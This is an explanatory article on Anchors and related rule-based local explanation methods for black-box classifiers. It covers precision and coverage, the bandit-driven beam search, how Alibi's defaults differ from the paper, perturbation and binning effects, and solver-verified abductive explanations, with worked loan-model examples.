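# Anchors and rule-based local explanations of black-box classifiers

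## What is a local rule explanation, and what do precision and coverage measure?

A local rule explanation explains one prediction of a classifier with a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the prediction is almost always this". Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan. The explanation might be that the applicant has a low income and is under 25, and that the software nearly always refuses applicants who fit that description. The rule is local because it describes the classifier's behavior only for those applicants.

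People mostly want such explanations for black-box classifiers, which they can query for predictions but whose inner workings are unknown or unreadable. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) include neural networks, large ensembles of decision trees and hard-coded expert systems in this category. An explainer that relies only on queries can handle all of these, provided it is allowed to send as many as it needs. Guidotti and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in a court case or when a company stress-tests its own product.

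### Instances, predicates and perturbations

The instance is the single input whose prediction needs explaining. A predicate is one condition on an input, such as "income at most 900" or "the word 'bad' is present". A rule is a set of predicates that must all hold, followed by a predicted class. A rule can explain the instance only if the instance satisfies its predicates.

Predicates also have to use features that a person can understand. A text classifier may turn each word into a long list of numbers, and a condition on the 212th number would mean nothing to a reader. The explainer therefore uses a second description of the same input, for instance a record of which words are present. This description can't express some of the model's behavior. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list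 of which image patches are present or absent can't express this, because the sepia tone covers every patch.

To find out which conditions matter, a method has to try randomly altered versions of the instance, which it draws from a perturbation distribution. For tabular data, it can hold the features in the rule fixed and copy the rest of the row from a randomly chosen record. For a sentence, it can keep the words in the rule and replace the others with similar words of the same part of speech. A rule's precision and coverage are both probabilities under the perturbation distribution, so they depend heavily on which distribution is chosen.

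### Linear explanations and their unclear range

Before rules, the usual local explanation was a short list of feature weights. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches off random parts of the instance, such as some of the words in a text, and records the black box's prediction for each altered version. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights to these predictions, counting versions close to the instance more heavily. Those weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu; "sneeze" and "headache" count toward the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful set of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating how well the linear model fits on the sampled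 inputs and showing the estimate to the user.

Feature weights can describe a model accurately near one input without showing how far from that input they still apply. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, illustrate this with a neural network that predicts the sentiment of reviews. The network labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME's explanation gives "not" a positive influence, which is accurate for that sentence and its close variants. A reader who applies this explanation to a sentence with "not good" will wrongly expect "not" to make a positive label more likely there too.

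The corresponding rules are that "not" and "bad" together give a positive prediction, and "not" and "good" together give a negative one. If a sentence contains neither pair, the reader knows that neither rule applies and that the prediction could be either positive or negative. The drawback is that a local rule doesn't give a number for each feature, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out in contrasting it with LIME's local linear model. {"not", "bad"} alone doesn't show which of the two words contributed more to the prediction.

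### Precision, coverage and anchors

Write f for the black box, x for the instance, D for the perturbation distribution and A for a rule. Let A(z) = 1 if an input z satisfies every predicate in A, and 0 otherwise. Ribeiro and colleagues then define two quantities:

- prec(A), the precision of A, is the probability that f(z) = f(x) when z comes from D and A(z) = 1.
- cov(A), the coverage of A, is the probability that A(z) = 1 when z comes from D.

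Among the inputs that satisfy a rule, precision is the share that the model puts in the rule's class. Coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. An anchor for x is a rule A with A(x) = 1 and prec(A) ≥ τ, where the user chooses the threshold τ (tau). The 2018 paper sets it to 0.95. When several rules qualify, the one with the largest coverage is preferable because it applies to the most inputs.

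Precision here compares the model's output on one input with its outputs on others that satisfy the rule. It doesn't measure whether those outputs are correct. If a lender's model refused everyone with a certain postcode, the rule "this postcode, therefore refuse" would have precision 1, even if the refusals were unjust or unprofitable.

Coverage depends on which inputs are counted. The definition above uses D, which may depend on the instance, but Ribeiro and colleagues measure coverage in their experiments on a test set of real records. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines both precision and coverage over a single probability distribution on the whole input space. The same rule can score differently under each convention, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured over.

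Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, originally used "coverage" for how often people think they can predict a model's behavior and "precision" for how accurate those predictions are. They also used "effort" for the work of understanding or applying an explanation. They give the formula for a rule's precision and use the rule's length as a proxy for effort.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

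Suppose a model uses three yes/no features: whether a loan applicant has a low income, is young, and is jobless. Each is true half the time, independently of the others. The model denies the loan when the applicant has a low income and is young, jobless, or both. The instance to explain is an applicant with all three features, whom the model denies. A rule can require any subset of these features, including none, so there are eight possible rules.

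| Predicates in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 1 |
| young | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| jobless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| low income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| young, jobless | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| low income, young | 1 | 0.25 |
| low income, jobless | 1 | 0.25 |
| low income, young, jobless | 1 | 0.125 |

The empty rule applies to everyone, so its precision is the share of applicants whom the model denies. Half of the applicants have a low income, and the model denies the three quarters of those who are young or jobless, so the precision is 0.375. The rule "low income" has a precision of 0.75, and adding either "young" or "jobless" raises it to 1.

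With τ at 0.95, the last three rows are all anchors. The longest is the least useful because it applies to half as many people as the other two. Those two have the same precision, coverage and length, so there is no single best rule. One method might return "low income and young" and another "low income and jobless" for the same applicant, and both would be correct. Günther and colleagues allow for this by treating an anchor explanation as one of a set of valid explanations.

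If only one applicant in ten were jobless, {low income, jobless} would cover 5 percent of applicants, while {low income, young} would still cover 25 percent. Both rules would have precision 1. A method that minimizes rule length would still rank them equally, but one that maximizes coverage would select the rule about age.

Lowering the threshold τ to 0.7 makes {low income} an anchor on its own, with twice the coverage of the two-predicate rules. In experiments on real data, *ReasonX* (2026) also found that raising the precision required of Anchors produced longer rules with lower coverage.

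Requiring a precision of 1 can make a rule much longer. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) shows that a rule with precision 0.999999 can be arbitrarily shorter than the shortest rule with precision 1, even for a linear model. In its example, one feature has a weight of 1,000 and every other feature has a weight of 1. Suppose there are 2,000 of these light features, each present half the time, and the model denies applicants who score 1,500 points or more. Consider a rule that explains the denial of an applicant with every feature. Applicants with the heavy feature typically score about 2,000 points, so a rule that names only that feature fails far less than once in a million. To exclude failure altogether, the rule must also name 500 light features.

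### What happens when a rule gets longer

Adding a predicate to a rule never raises its coverage, because every input that satisfies the longer rule also satisfies the shorter one. Adding a predicate can raise or lower precision, although it never lowers it in the table above.

Now suppose the model denies a loan when income is low or the applicant has no job. The new instance is a low-income applicant who has a job, so the model denies the loan because of the income. The model denies three quarters of all applicants, which gives the empty rule a precision of 0.75. Adding the predicate "has a job", which is true of this applicant, lowers precision to 0.5. It excludes the applicants without a job, all of whom the model denies, and the model denies only the low-income applicants among the rest. The rule {low income} has precision 1 on its own.

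*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) explains that adding predicates to a rule can raise or lower precision for a single instance, but cannot lower the average precision over all instances. In the modified loan model, a random applicant's prediction matches that of another random applicant with probability 0.625 under the empty rule. Holding job status fixed raises the average to 0.75, although it lowers precision for the applicant above.

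Bassan and colleagues show that deleting predicates one at a time, starting from the full list of features, does not always yield a minimal rule for a single instance. The process stops when any further deletion would push precision below τ, but removing two predicates together may keep precision at or above τ even when removing either one alone does not. This problem disappears at τ = 1, because if every input that satisfies a rule gets the same prediction, adding predicates to the rule cannot lower its precision.

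### Sufficient conditions and counterfactual ones

An anchor is a sufficient condition that allows some exceptions. If the features it names stay as they are, the prediction will almost always stay the same. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler et al., 2026) places Anchors in a wider family of sufficient explanations, many of which allow no exceptions. For a table with a fixed set of columns, a sufficient condition always exists, because the complete list of an instance's values is one. That list is usually worthless as an explanation because it may fit no other instance.

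When texts vary in length, even a rule that requires every word of a text may not guarantee that text's label. "Great" can be a complete, positive review, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative. Anchors keeps the sentence length fixed when it perturbs text, so the precision it calculates never reflects this problem. The rule can still mislead a reader who applies it to a longer sentence.

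A counterfactual condition instead describes what would have to change for the prediction to change. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a "contrastive reason" if changing them can flip the output. Darwiche and Ji (2022) show in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that these sets correspond to what they call necessary reasons.

In the first loan model, a higher income alone would get the loan for the applicant with all three features. If their income stayed low, they would need to be both older and employed. A job alone would not be enough because they would still be young with a low income. Being older alone would not be enough because {low income, jobless} is sufficient for denial by itself. The anchor {low income, young} could therefore mislead this applicant, since it seems to suggest that an older applicant would fare better. A successful change has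 to break every rule of precision 1 that the instance satisfies, and the applicant has seen only one of them.

A counterfactual rule leads to a different class and is chosen so that the instance would need few changes to satisfy it. In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule explaining the refusal is that the applicant is at most 25, has no job, and asks for more than 5,000. Of the two counterfactual rules, one grants the loan to applicants over 25 who ask for at most 5,000, and the other grants it to applicants with a clerk's job and a car.

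### The methods and their usual test data

*Nothing Else Matters* introduced the first version of Anchors in 2016, under the name anchor-LIME. It looked for the shortest rule that met the precision requirement. For example, one rule stated that a salary model almost always predicts $50,000 or less for a person with no education beyond high school. The 2018 version made coverage the objective and added a search that tracks several candidate rules at once, using a bandit algorithm to decide where to direct the next query.

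LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), by Guidotti and colleagues, also dates from 2018. It trains a small decision tree to imitate the black box on synthetic inputs near the instance, then reads both the rule and the counterfactual rules off the tree. Guidotti and colleagues object that Anchors requires the user to specify a level of precision, which LORE does not. But a LORE rule is exact only for the tree, so how well the rule describes the black box depends on how well the tree imitates it.

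Experiments on these methods return again and again to five tabular datasets:

- Adult: the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- Recidivism: *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980* follows two cohorts released from the state's prisons, and models trained on it predict re-arrest.
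- COMPAS: this ProPublica dataset covers more than 10,000 defendants scored by a commercial risk algorithm, and Guidotti and colleagues have their models predict "high" as against "low or medium" risk.
- German credit: 1,000 people, each a "good" or "bad" creditor.
- Lending Club: loans made through a lending website, where a bad loan is one that ends in late payment or default.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors on Adult, the recidivism data and Lending Club in 2018, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on the same three datasets. LORE's original tests used Adult, COMPAS and German credit, so only Adult was used in the original tests of both methods.

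## How does Anchors find a rule?

Among the rules that an instance satisfies, Anchors looks for one whose precision is at least τ and whose coverage is as large as possible. It can only estimate precision by querying the black box on random samples, so it can never be completely sure that a rule qualifies. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore allow a small chance of error, δ (delta), and state the problem like this:

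Maximize cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A rule's precision is fixed but not known exactly, so the probability P refers to the random sampling used to estimate it. An unlucky set of samples can make a rule look more precise than it is, and δ limits how often this may happen.

### Too many rules to check

Each predicate is either in a rule or not, so an instance with d predicates satisfies 2^d rules. The loan model had three predicates and eight rules. A table with 12 columns gives 4,096 rules, and a review with 50 different words gives about 10^15. Estimating the precision of one rule can take hundreds of queries.

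Another option is to generate one very large set of perturbed inputs, label it with the black box and run an existing rule-learning method on it. Ribeiro and colleagues rejected this because it would take too many samples and queries, especially for text.

### Building a rule one predicate at a time

Anchors starts with no predicates and adds them one by one, so it examines only a small fraction of the possible rules:

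1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Extend each rule that survived the previous round by one more predicate that is true of the instance, in every possible way. Discard any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor so far.
3. Query the black box on samples that satisfy the candidates until it is clear enough which B of them have the highest precision. Keep those B.
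4. Test each surviving rule against τ. If a rule passes and has larger coverage than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best anchor.
5. Go back to step 2. When no candidates remain, return the best anchor.

A beam search keeps several candidates at a time, and the beam width B is the number it keeps. With B = 1, the search is greedy. It keeps only the candidate that looks most precise and ends at the first anchor it reaches.

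Step 2 can safely discard candidates that cover less than the best anchor, because adding conditions to a rule can't increase its coverage. Checking coverage doesn't require querying the model, since coverage depends only on which inputs satisfy the rule.

For the 50-word review and a beam width of 10, each round has at most 500 candidates. The search takes at most 50 rounds, because the rule that contains every predicate matches the instance exactly and is always an anchor. It therefore evaluates at most 25,000 rules.

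### Where to spend the queries

In step 3, Anchors has to rank the candidates without wasting queries. Drawing equally many samples for every candidate would use many queries on rules that are obviously poor. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at random with its own unknown average, and a player learns about an arm only by pulling it. In Anchors, every candidate rule is an arm. To pull it, Anchors draws an input that satisfies the rule and queries the black box. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the prediction for the instance and 0 otherwise, so the arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

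Bandit problems can have different goals. *Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure* (Kaufmann, 2014) gives the example of a doctor with several untested treatments. The doctor might want to cure as many patients as possible during the trial, or might only want to find the best treatment and prescribe it afterwards. Anchors is closer to the second case, because a query uses the same resources whether or not the prediction changes.

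The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues chose for this is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013). It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of each candidate. When B = 1, it repeatedly draws a sample for two candidates:

- the one with the highest observed precision so far;
- the one with the highest upper bound among the rest, which is the most serious rival.

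Anchors stops sampling when the candidate rule with the highest estimated precision has a lower bound no more than ε below the highest upper bound of any other candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, that rule's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

For a larger beam, KL-LUCB separates the B candidates with the highest observed precision from the rest. It then samples the top-group candidate with the lowest lower bound and the remaining candidate with the highest upper bound, because these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. In Kaufmann's six-arm illustration, the two middle arms get 346 and 330 draws, and no other arm gets more than 120.

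Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan also compared this approach with "racing", which samples all remaining arms equally and eliminates them one at a time. They found strong evidence that choosing the arms adaptively works better.

These guarantees apply to one round of the search. If each of four rounds has up to a 5 percent chance of a bad selection, the chance of at least one bad selection could be as high as 20 percent. Even if the choice in every round is near-optimal, the final rule may not have the largest possible coverage.

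### How the confidence bounds work

Suppose Anchors has drawn n samples that satisfy a rule, and the model gave a share p of them the same prediction as the instance. The bounds use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two yes/no probabilities:

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The value d(p, q) is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. It measures how poorly a true precision of q would explain an observed share of p. The lower and upper bounds are the smallest and largest q for which n × d(p, q) ≤ β, where β (beta) sets how cautious the bounds are. As the number of samples n grows, fewer values of q meet this condition, so the bounds move closer together.

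Suppose 97 of 100 samples for a rule get the same prediction, and β is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. At q = 0.91, n × d(p, q) is 2.9, just inside the limit, so the lower bound is close to 0.91. The upper bound is about 0.995. The observed precision is above 0.95, but the true precision could easily be below it, so Anchors can't yet certify the rule at τ = 0.95 and has to keep sampling. If the share stays at 97 percent, the lower bound reaches 0.95 after about 613 samples.

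The cost depends heavily on how far the rule's precision is from the threshold:

| Share of samples with the same prediction | Approximate samples needed for a lower bound of 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 99% | 121 |
| 97% | 613 |
| 96% | 2,660 |
| 95.1% | 283,000 |

Rejecting a poor rule is much cheaper. If only 12 of 16 samples get the same prediction, the upper bound is already below 0.95.

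A simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, subtracts √(β/2n) from the observed share, whatever that share is. For 97 out of 100, it gives a lower bound of 0.85, compared with 0.91 for the KL bound. At the same observed share, it would need about 3,745 samples to reach 0.95. *A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) points out that KL bounds may make little difference when all the averages are well away from 0 and 1. For example, showing that a rule with an observed precision of 0.52 is above 0.50 takes about 3,744 samples with the KL bound, about as many as with Hoeffding's. KL bounds help Anchors because it looks for rules with precision close to 1.

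The value ln(1/0.05) is enough for a single check of a single rule, after a number of samples that someone fixed in advance. KL-LUCB compares many candidates and looks at the bounds again after every step, which gives chance many more opportunities to mislead it. Its real exploration rate is therefore stricter:

β = ln(k × K × t^α / δ)

Here K is the number of candidates, t counts the sampling steps, and k and α are constants. Kaufmann shows that the guarantee holds if α is greater than 1 and k is greater than 1 + 1/(α − 1). Alibi, an open-source Python library from the company Seldon, includes a version of Anchors. It sets α to 1.1 and k to 405.5, then adds the logarithm of the result as a further margin. With 12 candidates and δ = 0.05, β is about 14.8 at the second step, and the lower bound for 97 out of 100 falls from 0.91 to 0.78.

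### A search on the loan model

The first loan model denies low-income applicants who are young, jobless, or both. For the applicant with all three features, a greedy search with τ = 0.95 goes like this.

The empty rule has a precision of 0.375, so a few samples are enough to reject it. The first round has three candidates: "low income" with a precision of 0.75, and "young" and "jobless" with 0.5 each. KL-LUCB samples them until "low income" is clearly ahead. Its precision is still well below the required 0.95, so the search continues.

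In the next round the candidates are {low income, young} and {low income, jobless}. Both have a precision of 1, so every sample agrees and KL-LUCB can't separate them. Both upper bounds are 1, so with ε = 0.1 sampling stops once the leader's lower bound reaches 0.9. The search keeps one of the two rules by chance. With β = ln(1/0.05), 59 agreeing samples are enough to certify that rule, and Anchors returns it with a coverage of 0.25. The rule with all three predicates has a coverage of only 0.125, so the search would discard it without querying the classifier.

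### What greedy search misses

The greedy version does not use coverage to choose between candidates. This makes no difference in the loan model, because both two-predicate rules cover a quarter of applicants. But in the variant where only one applicant in ten is jobless, {low income, young} covers five times as many applicants as {low income, jobless}, and greedy search may return either. A beam width of 2 fixes this, because Anchors keeps both rules after the round, both pass the test, and it returns the one with the larger coverage.

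Greedy search also can't undo an early choice. For example, a bank's model accepts a card payment if the card and the shop are both foreign or both domestic. It also accepts any small daytime payment from a known customer. The payment to explain is a small daytime payment from a known customer, made with a foreign card at a foreign shop. As in the loan model, each feature is true half the time, independently of the others.

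{foreign card, foreign shop} is an anchor with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, but either predicate alone has a precision of only 0.5625, because a foreign card affects the model's output only in combination with the shop's location. "Known customer" has a precision of 0.625. If greedy search ranks the candidates correctly, it picks one of the three predicates about the customer, the amount or the time of day, then adds the other two. The resulting three-predicate rule covers 0.125 of payments, half as many as {foreign card, foreign shop}.

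With a beam width of 10, the search keeps all five single predicates and then all ten pairs, including {foreign card, foreign shop}. That pair passes the test, and every three-predicate rule covers too little to replace it. On larger inputs, though, beam search can miss good rules. In a 50-word text, two words that matter only in combination could both miss the top ten in the first round, and the search might never try them together.

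### Published settings and running time

Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.95. They left studying how sensitive the results are to these values for future work. Each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes to generate. Predictions close to the model's decision boundary tend to need longer rules, and so more rounds; one rule in the paper has nine conditions.

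They also warn that KL-LUCB can need a very large number of samples when two candidates have almost the same precision. Aziz, Anderton and colleagues (2018), in *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*, derive an upper bound on the sampling cost of a variant of KL-LUCB that shows why. In their bound, the cost of separating a weaker arm from the best one is roughly proportional to

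1 / max(ε²/2, d*),

where d* is the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily samples can tell the two arms apart. For rules with precisions of 0.90 and 0.80, 1/d* is about 99. For precisions of 0.90 and 0.89 it is about 7,500. The tolerance ε limits the damage: at ε = 0.1, the cost factor can't exceed 200 however close the two rules are. (These are relative costs. The full bound multiplies them by constants and by a factor that depends on δ.)

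With ε = 0, the tie in the loan model would keep KL-LUCB sampling forever, since neither rule's lower bound could overtake the other's upper bound. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest raising ε or δ, or setting a maximum number of samples. With a larger ε, however, the search may keep a noticeably less precise candidate instead of a better one.

The test against τ can be slow for a similar reason. In the paper's version, Anchors samples a rule until its lower bound is above τ or its upper bound is below τ. A rule with a true precision of 0.951 could need hundreds of thousands of samples, as in the table above. Raising ε doesn't help, because this test doesn't use ε.

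### How Alibi differs from the paper

Alibi follows the same steps, but its default settings make the search faster and less strict. Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* lists these defaults for tables:

| Setting | Published value | Alibi default |
|---|---|---|
| Beam width B | 10 | 1 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Error probability δ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 |

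The parameter names can cause confusion. In Alibi, "tau" is the tolerance ε, while the precision threshold has the name "threshold".

Alibi also relaxes the test against τ. According to Seldon's source code, a rule passes if its observed precision is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ − 0.05. At the usual threshold of 0.95, the lower bound only has to exceed 0.90. The rule with 97 agreements in 100 samples therefore passes without the 500 or so extra samples that the published test would require. With the default settings, even 96 out of 100 is enough. This margin avoids endless sampling of rules very close to the threshold, but it also accepts some rules whose true precision is below 0.95.

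A wider beam makes the test more demanding, because more rules could pass by luck. At B = 10, with 12 available predicates and δ = 0.05, Alibi sets β to 7.7 instead of 3.0. A rule with 97 percent agreement would then need about 1,570 samples for its lower bound to reach 0.95, though Alibi accepts a slightly lower bound because of the margin.

Other changes save time without altering the aim of the search. Alibi queries the black box in batches of 100 instead of one sample at a time. It also stores its samples and reuses them. If an input drawn for {low income} describes a young applicant, it also counts toward {low income, young}.

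The default beam width of 1 matters most for the rule that a user finally sees. Alibi has an option to stop at the first valid rule, which is off for tables and on for text, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*. The option makes no difference at a beam width of 1, because once the single surviving rule is found valid, every candidate for the next round extends it and can't have larger coverage. Alibi discards them all and the search ends. In practice, the default search looks for a short rule and never compares the coverage of two valid ones.

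Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, report that the default implementation of Anchors for text likewise minimizes the number of words in the rule instead of maximizing coverage. They explain that coverage can take a lot of computation, and may be impossible to compute if no collection of texts is available at prediction time. Ribeiro and colleagues justify short rules in their greedy version by arguing that they are likely to have higher coverage and take less effort to understand.

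Shorter rules don't always cover more inputs than longer ones. Suppose one predicate is true of 5 percent of inputs and is an anchor by itself. Two other predicates, each true of 80 percent of inputs and independent of each other, form an anchor only as a pair. The pair covers 64 percent of inputs, but a search that stops at the first valid rule will return the single predicate. A user who wants the wider rule has to raise the beam width and, for text, turn off early stopping, which increases the number of queries.

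Alibi can fail to find any anchor, which can't happen in the published algorithm. Alibi sorts numerical features into bins, by default at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so even a rule with every predicate covers inputs that differ from the instance, and the model may classify some of them differently. If it finds no anchor, Alibi issues a warning and returns the candidate rule with the highest estimated precision.

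## What does an anchor's 95 percent precision guarantee?

An anchor's 95 percent precision means that when Anchors draws altered versions of the instance that satisfy the rule, the black box should give at least 95 percent of them the same prediction as the instance. The guarantee covers other inputs, such as future applicants, reviews or photographs, only if they resemble the altered versions.

### How Anchors alters tables, texts and images

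When Anchors alters a row of a table, it keeps the values that the rule fixes and replaces the rest with values from a single record, which Ribeiro and colleagues take from a validation dataset. The replacement values fit together, but they may not fit the fixed ones.

Alibi's documentation describes three ways to replace words in a text: with similar words, with a placeholder, or with words that a language model predicts from the context. The user can also set the probability of replacing each word, which is 0.5 in the documentation's examples. This setting can determine which rules qualify as anchors. Suppose a review contains five words of praise, and the model labels it positive as long as at least one of them remains. If the sampler swaps each word for a placeholder with probability 0.5, all five disappear in only one sample in 32, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.97 and counts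 as an anchor. If the sampler replaced every word outside the rule, the empty rule's precision would be 0.

In *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, Delaunay (2024) compared two of these samplers on a logistic regression model. For movie reviews, the rules averaged 6.7 words with similar-word replacement and 3.6 with placeholders. For tweets, they averaged 4.6 words with similar-word replacement and 6.4 with placeholders. Each average comes from only ten texts.

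Ribeiro and colleagues divide an image into patches, keep the patches in the rule and cover the rest with another photograph. They concede that the results are unrealistic. In their example, a network predicts "beagle" with over 90 percent confidence even when parts of the dog appear under water or on a human body. Such pictures reveal something about how the network behaves, but precision measured on them is weak evidence of precision on ordinary photographs.

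### The same rule in two populations

In the first loan model, where the features are independent, {low income} has a precision of 0.75 and fails at τ = 0.95. Now suppose that 96 percent of low-income applicants are young or jobless, so the model denies them. The precision of {low income} among real applicants is then 0.96, and the rule passes even though the model hasn't changed.

Anchors might reject a rule that is correct for 96 percent of the actual applicants it covers. Suppose a model denies low-income applicants who are young or jobless, and the rule predicts denial for anyone with a low income. Half of all applicants have a low income, and 96 percent of them are young or jobless, compared with 54 percent of the others, so 75 percent of all applicants are young or jobless. To test the rule, Anchors fixes the low income and copies age and job status from a randomly chosen applicant.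 The model denies 75 percent of these altered versions, so Anchors estimates the rule's precision at 0.75, below the 0.95 threshold.

The estimated precision can also be too high. If 96 percent of all applicants were young or jobless, but only 60 percent of low-income applicants were, Anchors would accept the rule {low income}. The rule would then be wrong for 40 percent of real low-income applicants.

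Sarpong and Commey describe the same choice for methods that produce feature weights. A method can draw the missing features while ignoring the known ones, or draw them from cases that share the known values. The two approaches give the same results only when the features are independent.

Sampling real records that match the rule describes the population better, but it can produce rules about features that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only income and refuses applicants whose income is low, and 96 percent of tenants have a low income. Among real tenants, the rule "tenant, therefore refuse" has a precision of 0.96, although the model never uses housing status. If the sampler drew income independently of housing status, the rule's precision would fall below 0.95 unless nearly all applicants had low incomes.

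An anchor's precision on real records can therefore fall below the threshold even when the search works as intended. In one experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, anchors for a neural network trained on the recidivism data had an average precision of 93.4 percent on held-out records. A rule's precision can also change after deployment. If a lender began to attract older low-income applicants with jobs, the rule {low income} would become less precise even if the model did not change.

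### Where the exceptions fall

Precision is an average over everyone who satisfies the rule. In the population where {low income} has a precision of 0.96, the exceptions are all older applicants with jobs. The model grants every one of them a loan, so the rule is always wrong for this group. An applicant therefore can't read 0.96 as their own chance of refusal.

Günther and colleagues prove more generally that if the black box could be any decision tree, however deep, an anchor with precision below 1 is completely uninformative in their formal sense. A deep enough tree can behave in any way on small parts of the region the rule describes while the anchor still reaches the required precision. Anchors become informative if their precision is exactly 1 or if the tree's depth has a known limit. This is a worst-case result, so anchors may still be useful for typical models, but a reader who applies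 an imperfect anchor to a particular new input is also assuming that the model is fairly simple.

### What δ covers

The error probability δ applies separately to each round's choice of candidates and to each test against τ. With a beam width of 10, three rounds can involve 30 tests. If each test has up to a 5 percent chance of accepting a bad rule, the chances add up to 150 percent, so the sum doesn't limit the overall risk. The actual risk is usually much lower, because a rule with a precision of 0.7 has almost no chance of passing. But the search returns the passing rule with the largest coverage, so a broad rule that passes by luck can displace a valid narrower one. Alibi's stricter bounds for wide beams reduce this risk.

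In every version, δ covers only sampling error. More samples make the estimate of precision under the perturbation distribution more accurate, but they can't make that distribution match the real population.

### What binning does to a rule

Anchors divides continuous features into bins, so a rule's conditions can begin and end only at bin edges. Suppose a model refuses every applicant with an income below 1,000 and ignores all other features. The income bins have edges at 900, 1,500 and 2,400, each bin holds a quarter of applicants, and incomes are spread evenly within the second bin.

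For an applicant who earns 800, "income at most 900" is an anchor with a precision of 1. It covers 25 percent of applicants, but the model refuses about 29 percent. A reader might wrongly take 900 for the model's cutoff.

For an applicant who earns 950, no anchor exists. The condition "income between 900 and 1,500" has a precision of only 0.17, because the model accepts most people in that range. "Income at most 1,500" reaches 0.58. Adding conditions on other features doesn't help if those features are unrelated to income. Alibi would return a rule that falls short of 95 percent precision, even though "income below 1,000" explains the refusal perfectly.

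In *Improving Anchor-based Explanations* (2020), Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët proposed choosing the bin edges with MDLP, a method based on the minimum description length principle. MDLP chooses cut points that separate the black box's predicted classes, and it adds a cut only when the improvement justifies another bin. The paper compares MDLP with quartiles, deciles, a simpler entropy-based method and k-means clustering, which groups nearby values without using the predictions.

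Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and normalized coverage, which is the rule's coverage divided by the share of inputs in the predicted class. Delaunay gives these results for logistic regression, from 100 instances per dataset. (The Titanic data concern which passengers survived.)

| Binning method | Titanic: F1 | Titanic: conditions per rule | Adult: F1 | Adult: conditions per rule |
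|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLP | 0.93 | 2.58 | 0.96 | 8.03 |
| Quartiles | 0.42 | 3.52 | 0.98 | 6.41 |
| Deciles | 0.33 | 4.72 | 0.66 | 7.89 |
| Entropy | 0.42 | 3.52 | 0.66 | 8.23 |
| K-means | 0.42 | 4.18 | 0.66 | 9.16 |

MDLP had the best average rank across the study's five datasets, three of them synthetic. But on the Adult dataset, quartiles gave shorter rules and higher scores for all four types of model tested. The difference was large with a support vector machine, where quartiles scored 0.98 and MDLP scored 0.66.

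Another option is to avoid bins. Lopardo and colleagues point to Amoukou and Brunel's Minimal Sufficient Rules, a similar method from 2022 that works directly with continuous features.

### Rules that hold for every input

An abductive explanation is a set of the instance's feature values that provably determines the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is usually minimal, so removing any value would break the guarantee. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives "sufficient reason" and "PI-explanation" as other names for it.

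In the first loan model, {low income, young} and {low income, jobless} are both abductive explanations. {low income} alone isn't one in either population, because the model would grant a loan to an older low-income applicant with a job. The number of such applicants doesn't matter, even if it is zero.

Proving this kind of rule requires access to the model's internal structure. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees and choose the class with the highest total. They translated every path through every tree into a logical constraint, then used a solver to search for an input that satisfies the rule but gets a different prediction. Any such input is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the rule always holds.

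The same check can build an abductive explanation. The program starts with all of the instance's values and tries removing them one at a time. It leaves a value out only if the solver proves that the remaining values still guarantee the prediction.

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small model that classifies animals. For a pit viper, Anchors returned the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail. The rule leaves out the tail and includes hair and teeth, which this model doesn't use. The solver's corrected rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

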